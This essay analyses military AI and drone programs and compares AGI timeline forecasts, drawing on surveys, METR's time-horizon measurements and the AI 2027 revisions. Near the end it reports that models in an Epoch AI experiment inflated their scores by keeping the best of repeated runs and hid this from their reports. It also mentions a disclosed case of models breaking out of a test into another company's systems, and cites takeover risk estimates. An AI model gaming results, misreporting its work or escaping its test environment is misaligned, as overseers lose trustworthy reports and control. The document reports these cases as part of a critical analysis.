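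Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, argue that Replicator was never only about drones. Their main concern was the "valley of death" between a working prototype and large-scale production, and they note that the initiative's approach and funding survived a change of president. They have an interest in this verdict, since Hicks launched the initiative and Sherman wrote her speeches. They may be right about the lasting effect, but that claim would need to be tested separately.

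Their history also describes an earlier Pentagon program in which officials field-tested 23 experimental projects and found nine (39%) mature enough to pass to the armed services for further development and production. Those projects had already won a competition, so the success rate for ordinary military prototypes may well be lower.

Counting drones is also a poor way to measure autonomy. One of the systems the Pentagon chose, the Switchblade 600, is a small missile that circles until its operator picks a target. Thousands of these would have given the armed forces more firepower without letting a machine choose what to attack.

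The same caution applies to newer programs. In the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, companies compete for orders of small attack drones in contests called Gauntlets. The winners of the first contest received orders for 1,500 to 3,000 drones each. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* reports that only one of the eleven winning designs had arrived in full by early July, when Neros Technologies completed its order of 2,400. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second contest. If the suppliers can't get enough parts, that figure will again describe orders rather than deliveries.

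In November the Pentagon announced that one office had sent more than 25,000 "unmanned systems and counter-drone capabilities" to the Middle East during 2026, for about $782 million. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 of them were defences against drones. The rest, roughly 6% of the total, were about 1,300 one-way attack drones and 100 uncrewed craft for use on or under the water. Even so, 1,400 uncrewed vehicles in one region within a year is probably more than Replicator delivered everywhere in two years.

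### The deadlines of 2026

The Department of War gave each of its seven pace-setting projects six months, ending on 9 July 2026, for a first demonstration. A "transition-partner user", meaning a unit or office that would later take over the product, had to carry out the demonstration.

GenAI.mil passed easily because staff were already using it when the strategy appeared. According to Stanley, its users had also deployed more than 60,000 AI agents by May, which probably counts as a demonstration for the project on office agents. Stanley said Swarm Forge was in tests with two other Pentagon drone organizations. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Agent Network launched on 26 June, about two weeks before the deadline.

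However, a launch is not a demonstration by a user, and Stanley had already told Congress in May that all seven projects had launched. There seems to be no public description of a demonstration for Open Arsenal or Project Grant, the two intelligence projects. Secrecy may explain this, but the result remains unknown to outsiders.

It is even harder to check whether the Pentagon follows the 30-day rule for new AI models. That would require a list of when every important model was released and when military users could first open it on each network, and the Pentagon has not published such a list. Its dispute with Anthropic, a leading developer, also makes the rule hard to meet as written, because officials have been trying since February to stop using the company's models.

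A better record might come from the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in order to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programs together. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, it is meant to combine buying drones with using them, so that units and engineers can adapt designs quickly. The team preparing it issued a one-page memo on 30 November with these dates, as Vincent later reported:

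- by 4 December 2026, send instructions to the forces and direct the services to create careers in robotics
- by 31 December 2026, consult Congress on the command's legal powers
- by 7 January 2027, send the president a nominee for commander
- by 1 October 2027, reach "initial operational capability"

It will be easy to check whether the president receives a name in January. The October target of "initial operational capability" is vaguer, because the term usually means that an organization can do some of its job, and the memo does not specify which part. A new command of this kind also needs a law from Congress. If Congress does not pass one, the memo allows the defense secretary to delegate existing powers, so the Pentagon might declare success in October with a much weaker organization than Hegseth described.

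The Air Force has set a clearer target for aircraft. It wants 500 of its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters, by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Anyone judging whether it met the target will only need to decide whether an aircraft counts on delivery or once a squadron can use it in combat.

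### What machines decide in late 2026

The war in Ukraine has produced the most widespread use of limited autonomy. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by watching its video. The radio link often fails near the target because the enemy jams it or the drone drops behind a hill. On drones with terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. Software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone for the last few hundred meters.

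In this arrangement, the pilot chooses the target and the machine only steers the drone to it. Engineers have also built drones that can search an area and pick a target themselves, but public evidence does not show how often units let them do so. Even the more limited version matters because so many drones are in use. Stanley put Ukraine's production at millions of drones a year, many costing less than $1,000.

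American forces now have one-way attack drones too. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reports that the first US squadron went to the Middle East in December 2025 with LUCAS, a cheap model that can take off from a ship. People typically choose the target before launch, and the drone navigates to it. It may fly for hours after the last human decision, so the main risk is that the situation at the target changes before the drone arrives.

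The older MQ-9 Reaper is much less autonomous. A ground crew flies it, studies the video and fires its weapons. The Air Force lost dozens of Reapers in the Iran war and wants a cheaper replacement sooner, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). A large fleet of cheap aircraft would need many more crews if each one needed as many people as a Reaper, so these losses may do more to promote autonomy than any review did.

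Collaborative Combat Aircraft are meant to work with less supervision. A person assigns a task, such as searching ahead of a fighter, and the software works out the maneuvers and flies the aircraft. The Air Force plans to have people make the decisions about using weapons. The aircraft are still in flight tests, so nobody knows how well this division of tasks will work when a pilot is busy and the enemy is jamming the link.

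Swarms are at a similar stage in the United States. In a swarm, the machines would decide how to space themselves, which area each should search and which should replace a lost member. Stanley called Swarm Forge "semi-autonomous". If he was using the Pentagon's definition for weapons, people select the targets, but he did not specify this in his statement to Congress.

The most consequential use of AI in 2026 was in planning software rather than robots. US forces used the Maven Smart System to plan attacks in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. Maven combines images, signals and other intelligence, marks possible targets, and gives commanders a shared picture of the battle. It selects what to bring to an analyst's attention, but officers decide what to strike. By May, Maven had more than 50,000 users.

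Claims about its speed need careful reading. Stanley told Congress that AI had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", but wrote on the next page of the same statement that coordinating targets in the region had gone from weeks to hours. For example, cutting two days to ten seconds makes a process about 17,000 times faster, while cutting two weeks to four hours makes it 84 times faster. The claims could both be true if they describe different steps, such as finding a vehicle in an image and getting every headquarters to agree on the attack. Neither claim shows how long a person spent checking each target.

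A strike in Minab killed about 120 children at a school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. It also reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average does not mean that anyone approved the school in 86 seconds, because planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before the war, and many teams would have worked at once.

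Palantir, which makes Maven, denies there is evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

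The public evidence is therefore too weak to show whether AI caused the deaths. Old intelligence could have led to the same mistake with paper maps, but a system that ranks hundreds of sites can also give a bad record more prominence, or make its age easy for a hurried officer to miss. Maven's records could probably settle much of this. Investigators would need to know whether the software proposed the site, what date it displayed for the information, and how long the officer who approved the strike looked at it.

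Newer tools will put more pressure on that officer. In June, Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* on AI agents that would do more than mark possible targets, and on continuing concerns about how to govern them. The commander would still choose, but a commander given five options and one minute to decide can spend only 12 seconds on the evidence for each.

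## Experts who expect general AI sooner than the reviews did

JASON's view that AGI was far away was common in 2016. In May and June of that year, around the time of JASON's first briefings, Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) answered. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents paired several dates with probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, and the average of these curves reached 50% in 2061.

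The same average forecast gave a 10% chance by 2025. People who buy submarines for use in the 2080s normally prepare for events with a 10% chance of happening. JASON wrote only that AGI was not advancing quickly, so officials couldn't tell how likely JASON thought it was.

The survey is also relevant to JASON's statement that most computer scientists thought talk of existential threats was uninformed. Grace and colleagues asked what would follow if such machines existed, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Researchers who considered the subject absurd would be unlikely to give that answer. JASON could not have used the results, which appeared four months after its report.

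The researchers also expected some skills to arrive later than they did. They predicted that machines would write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in 2022. They predicted that machines would drive trucks by 2027, though driverless trucks still run only on a few chosen routes.

### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and repeated both questions in later surveys. The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals.

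| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the forecast dates for the two should be close together. Researchers instead put them about a lifetime apart, probably because "every task" makes them think of a list of problems, while "every occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a ship's captain. Neither date should be treated as accurate to the nearest decade.

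Smaller changes to the question also affect the forecasts. People who named the year in which a given probability would be reached tended to give earlier dates than people who named the probability for a given year. A definition that includes physical work, as "every task" does, should also lead to later dates than one limited to thinking, such as the one in Senator Rounds's bill.

The change in the forecasts over time is more trustworthy than any single date because the wording of the questions stayed the same. The task date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of that shift was probably a reaction to one striking product, but the respondents worked on AI for a living, and most of them had not expected it.

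### What officials and researchers expected in 2026

National security professionals now give much earlier dates than the researchers did. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Of the respondents, 63% expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035, with superintelligence about five years later.

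The median survey respondent also put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. This wide spread suggests that respondents had different events in mind. Six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. Someone who counts that kind of escape as operating outside human control would say it has already happened, while someone thinking of a permanent takeover would not.

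A quarter of respondents put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. Among those who also said how much risk they would accept, 61% gave an estimate at or above their limit. Respondents were doubtful about AI in nuclear command and control, where their greatest fear was an accident rather than an enemy attack. For the armed forces generally, they ranked AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command as the top risk.

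The respondents were not a random sample of officers. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that the dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but the respondents could easily have read those forecasts first, which makes the agreement less reassuring. Their beliefs still matter, even if they are wrong, because they write threat assessments and sit on the committees that would have to respond.

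The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, published in July 2026, asked foreign policy experts what the world would look like in 2035. Respondents split on whether the ability to build frontier models would stay with a few actors (46%) or spread to dozens of states and other groups (54%). Only 5% thought domestic regulators and courts would keep up with AI, and more than 70% named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. These results don't give a date for AGI, but the split over who will be able to build frontier models is about as important to a defence planner as the date, because a dangerous model that two companies own calls for different preparations from one that anybody can download.

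In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), which states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They chose to sign, so their number doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Favouring a slowdown or halt is an opinion about policy, which a researcher could hold because they think AGI is near or because present systems are already doing harm.

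Not every panel expects fast progress. Gizmodo reported that experts assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute gave only a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI would do years of research in days or weeks and write prize-winning novels. They answered before the advances of 2026, and even a 23% chance is far too high for defence planners to ignore.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

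The most influential argument for early dates relies on one measurement, the 50% time horizon, which was introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks and then tests whether a model can do them. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours.

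METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task six times. Staff check for cheating and fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. On a logarithmic scale of length, the curve has the form

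$$p(T) = \frac{1}{1 + (T/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $T$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $T = h$, the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a machine can be left alone, and models usually finish much faster than people do. A 40-hour horizon in software does not mean that a drone could patrol by itself for 40 hours.

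Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If the horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

A 160-hour task, about a month of a person's work, is 20 times as long as an 8-hour task. Going from 8 hours to 160 takes $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ doublings, or about 30 months if the doubling time $d$ is seven months and 17 months if it is four.

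The original estimate of the doubling time $d$ was seven months, for models released since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the long run, but 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026 METR published new measurements on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling every 3.6 months.

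Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the formula gives these dates:

| Target | Doublings | If $d$ = 3.6 months | If $d$ = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours, a working month | 2 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| 2,000 hours, a working year | 5.6 | Summer 2028 | Early 2030 |

Forecasts made this way have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached about two hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a METR researcher's forecast from early 2026, which had a median of 24 hours for the end of that year and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. A model estimated at 12 hours came out within weeks, and by November the best models were at about 40 hours.

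### Objections to the method

Armed forces need success rates far above 50%. If $\beta$ is 1 and the curve holds at every task length, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so horizons at higher reliability probably do too. If so, week-long tasks at 99% are $\log_2 99 \approx 6.6$ doublings away, or about two years at the latest rate. The reply is reasonable, but nobody has measured a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

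The tasks are also mostly software problems with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR accepts this, and has found that models do worse on messier work and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons grew roughly exponentially there too, but their lengths were very different. A doubling time of seven or four months in software is therefore a reasonable guide to when AI will write the code for a mission planner, but a bad guide to when a truck will be able to drive itself across a shelled road.

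Judgment is even harder to measure. METR's November tests included some tests of judgment, and models did worse than people on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Another problem is the shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) disclosed in January that its suite had 31 tasks meant to take people eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is partly why the November tests were needed.

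In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors matter. Including the uncertainty in human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3. But an error that affects every model equally moves the dates by a fixed amount, and a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the latest rate. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the slope.

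The objection that most affects the dates is that no one knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as AGI, or even as an automated programmer. In April 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required for an automated programmer from three years to one, at 80% reliability. That change alone removed 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or six months at the rate he was assuming.

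Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time will stay constant. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take no more than

$$\frac{3.6}{1 - 0.9} = 36 \text{ months}$$

so the horizon becomes infinite within three years. Nobody should take that literally, but it shows how a small assumption, too small to see in a few years of data, can decide whether the forecast is "sometime in the 2030s" or "before 2030".

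### The scenario "AI 2027" and its revisions

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario "AI 2027" with several co-authors in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* notes that 2027 was the team's "most likely" year for fully autonomous coding and that some of them expected it later. Many readers took the scenario as a firm prediction.

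The scenario predicted that the Pentagon would start contracting directly with the leading AI company by early 2026, and that slow procurement would hold this back. The contracting came a little earlier than predicted. FutureSearch points out that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. However, the main obstacle in 2026 was a dispute over what the Pentagon could do with the model.

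The dates in the AI 2027 scenario first moved later. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describes a revision that put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. In February 2026 the scenario's forecasters scored their own predictions for 2025, which few defence reviews have done as openly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

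The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is defined as AI good enough that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the task-length method had "huge weaknesses", for the reasons above, and that they had come to prefer estimates of how much faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies.

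The largest change came in November, after METR examined one of those companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) set out to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing records, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

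These figures are uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the assessment to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster (about 2^0.8). That put this kind of acceleration five months ahead of the original scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. A company would then choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

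Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. If METR's estimate is right, a 4% forecast has a Brier score of $(0.04 - 1)^2 \approx 0.92$, close to the worst possible score of 1. Forecasters are right to change their minds after such a surprise, but there is less reason to trust the exact year they give, since their dates have moved several years later and then several years earlier in well under two years.

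### The November warnings and the replies

Other forecasters reacted to the same assessment. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, covered the argument for Defense One, a trade publication for the US military, under a headline that superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year.

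Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a podcast in which Christiano said that a takeover was possible within six to 12 months and called for a pause until AI companies have much better alignment and security. Christiano's long work on the problem gives his worry weight, but it is one person's judgment. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these revised forecasts and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He also thinks that some people are overreacting, and warns against any plan that fails if AI takes longer.

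The best reply to the earliest dates is that METR's assessment covers only some of the progress they require. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. Getting from there to AI that beats experts at everything might depend on data from the outside world, which better programming cannot supply. METR's assessment should not change the mind of anyone who already expected progress to stall at that step. Tadepalli also suspects that part of the speed-up came from more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training computing power that METR ruled out as the explanation.

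Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also separates the two questions, treating the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then run away. For that to happen, better AI has to supply more research labor, the extra labor has to produce more research even if computing power stays fixed, and the research has to produce better AI. A doubling of speed has already disproved the most pessimistic views of the second step, which implied that a shortage of computing power would prevent it, but a shortage could still limit progress later.

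The mainstream view among people who follow measurements of AI progress is now that AI will do most AI research within a year or two. Superintelligence in 2027 would require several further steps, none of which the published evidence tests directly.

### These forecasts beside JASON's

| | JASON, 2017 | Forecasters with early dates, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What they watched | People and money in research labelled "AGI" | Tasks that models can finish, and the pace inside companies |
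| Where generality comes from | A separate field, not advancing quickly | The same models that do ordinary commercial work |
| Pace | No sign of rapid advance | Steady doubling, or faster as AI helps with research |
| Date | None | 2027 to the early 2030s |
| What would prove them wrong | Not stated | Horizons that stop growing, or research that stops speeding up |

The forecasters' clearest advantage, shown in the last row, is that anyone can check their predictions. If the longest tasks that models can finish are still about a week long at the end of 2027, those who extrapolated will have been wrong.

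Critics can still apply JASON's doubt about AlphaGo to a time horizon measured on software tasks, and METR partly agrees. But one model now does many kinds of work, so a forecaster has to assume much less than in 2016 to predict that today's systems will lead to general AI.

These dates are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, not of when militaries will field it. Even if a superhuman AI researcher existed in 2027, navies would still have to wait for shipyards to build more mine-hunters. The forecasts matter more for decisions that depend on software alone, such as cyber defence or the safe storage of a model that an enemy might steal. The steering committee that Congress ordered ends in December 2027. On the earliest forecasts, AGI or something close to it arrives before the committee ends, and on the officials' median it arrives about five years afterwards.

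## Experts who expect slower progress or slower adoption

Some experts still doubt that machines will soon be able to do the work described in the early forecasts. Others accept that AI is improving quickly but expect armed forces to take years to use it. Testing these two views requires different evidence. If a model proves a famous theorem, that is evidence against the view that machines cannot reason, but it doesn't show that a navy can buy the model, test it and train a crew within a year.

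### Cummings on uncertainty

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with automation, gave a reason for doubt in the same month that JASON reported. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017) is her paper sorting tasks by the reasoning they need. Skill-based tasks, such as holding an aircraft level, need quick, practised responses. In rule-based tasks, people follow a known procedure, such as the checklist for an engine fire. Knowledge-based tasks have no procedure, so people have to work out what is happening and what to do. Experts do this best because they have met many unusual situations before.

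Tasks become more knowledge-based as uncertainty increases. An autopilot can hold a drone level in ordinary wind, and a programmed rule can send it home when the radio link fails. Neither can decide whether the people around a vehicle that the drone is following are fighters or wedding guests. Cummings thought computers were already better than people at some skill-based and rule-based tasks, but that people were better at decisions that required judgment under high uncertainty. In *Informing Autonomous System Design* (2018), she offered the framework to designers who divide work between people and machines.

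Cummings's framework implied that machines would master practised perception and movement before abstract reasoning, but general-purpose models have developed in nearly the opposite order. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention in *Humanity's First Exam* that AI has helped to produce computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they cite a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Neither task had a set procedure to follow.

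Her point about uncertainty holds up better, especially for uncertainty about what a sensor shows. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident but wrong answers in another, and that neither operators nor current systems can consistently notice this in time. "Will" is too strong, because some training carries over, but nobody knows how much until they have tested the algorithm in the new environment.

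### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic".

He updated the list in the summer of 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and declared several predictions safe before their dates arrived:

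- Driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026, so it would have to reach five times as many in 2027.
- No robot would give elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. Brooks knew of no solid demonstration of even one such task.
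- No robot would routinely carry packages from a vehicle to just inside the front door before 2028.

Most of the list consists of "no earlier than" predictions, which are hard to get wrong. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. Brooks's record therefore shows mainly that the enthusiasts of 2018 were too optimistic. His few "by" dates are a stricter test, and some were too early. For example, he predicted weekly tourist trips to the edge of space by 2026.

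Brooks also scores his own predictions, sometimes generously. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as a success, though he admits he had no idea what the big thing would be. But language models are deep learning, as he explains in the same scorecard. In January he still described them as producing something that sounds like an answer, and saw real progress mainly in narrow uses such as coding assistants. That description was already out of date, and became more so with the mathematical results of the following months.

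He has been much more reliable about machines that move. Waymo's taxis have no driver, but remote staff can tell a stuck car what to do, and gig workers come out to close doors that passengers leave open. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and waiting cars blocked junctions.

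A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. The requests fill about four operators' time. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, the company needs 50 operators. (These rates are invented, since Waymo does not publish its own.)

The same problem would be worse for a drone fleet. One operator might appear able to support 240 drones in a calm exercise, but jamming could leave them all needing help at once while also cutting their link to the operator. Military planners should therefore measure how much help a fleet needs under the worst conditions.

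Brooks also expects robot hands to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He has sold robots for decades, and his company makes wheeled ones that compete with the humanoids he criticizes. Still, he gives reasons that others can check. For example, he says that when companies demonstrate robots handling objects live, people are controlling the robots remotely. If he is right, military machines will be able to plan a repair long before they can carry it out in a cramped engine room.

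### The stall that did not happen

In October 2020 CNA, a nonprofit that does research for the US Navy, published *Artificial Intelligence: Emerging Themes, Issues, and Narratives* (Ilachinski, 2020). The report warned that progress in deep learning might be slowing, and cited reviews that found little real progress behind many announcements. One review compared 81 methods of shrinking neural networks and found no clear improvement over ten years. In another, simple techniques beat 11 of the 12 neural recommendation systems whose results could be reproduced.

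An analysis of more than 1,000 papers examined how much computing power deep learning needs. The best programs misclassified 11.5% of the pictures in the ImageNet test, and cutting this to 5% would take about 100,000 times more computing power, even on optimistic assumptions. Ilachinski advised the Pentagon to prepare for diminishing returns and concentrate on applying existing methods.

A factor of 100,000 sounds impossible, but steady growth can make up a lot of it. The same analysis equated three years of better algorithms with a tenfold increase in computing power, or about 2.15 times a year. If developers also quadruple the computing power they use each year, the combined gain is

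$$2.15 \times 4 \approx 8.6 \text{ times a year}$$

and reaching 100,000 takes a little over five years. The fourfold figure is an assumption, but it is close to what leading developers managed after 2020. They spent most of it on language models instead of ImageNet, and got large returns.

Ilachinski did report evidence of faster progress. OpenAI had found that training a network to the level of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, took 44 times less computation than it had eight years earlier. But he mistakenly treated slow progress on a set of older problems as a sign of how the whole field would progress. He also called AGI "at best, decades off". That forecast could still prove right, but it now looks much less likely than it did.

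| Sceptical claim | Made in | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People reason better than machines where no procedure exists | 2017 | Overtaken in mathematics, unsettled on the battlefield |
| Deep learning may be reaching diminishing returns | 2020 | Overtaken |
| AI is suited only to narrow tasks | 2020 | Overtaken |
| AGI is at best decades away | 2020 | Undecided, but now a minority view among forecasters |
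| Small changes to an input can make AI fail | 2020 | Still true |
| No driverless taxis in 50 big US cities before 2028 | 2018 | Almost certain to hold |
| Robot hands will stay far worse than human ones beyond 2036 | 2025 | Holding, with ten years to go |

The claims that have failed are about reasoning and generality in software, while those that have held up are about reliability or physical embodiment. The problems that remain are a greater obstacle to fielding autonomous vehicles soon than to fielding planning tools. Ilachinski's practical advice has also held up. He met two academics who told senior officers that a poker-playing algorithm could easily be applied to military operations. His reply, that the details of data and scale would prevent a quick transfer, is still a sound response to similar sales claims.

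### Can AI invent a training method?

The earliest forecasts depend on AI taking over AI research. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a direct test of this, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Researchers asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that described this method.

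Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by adapting older methods. But its technique slowed training. When the researchers compared the methods after similar running times and excluded improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the one with the highest score. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value, even if the method has no effect. The models' working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's report barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's did not mention them.

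Newer models whose training data probably included the human method also fell short of it. This suggests that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are difficult for these models.

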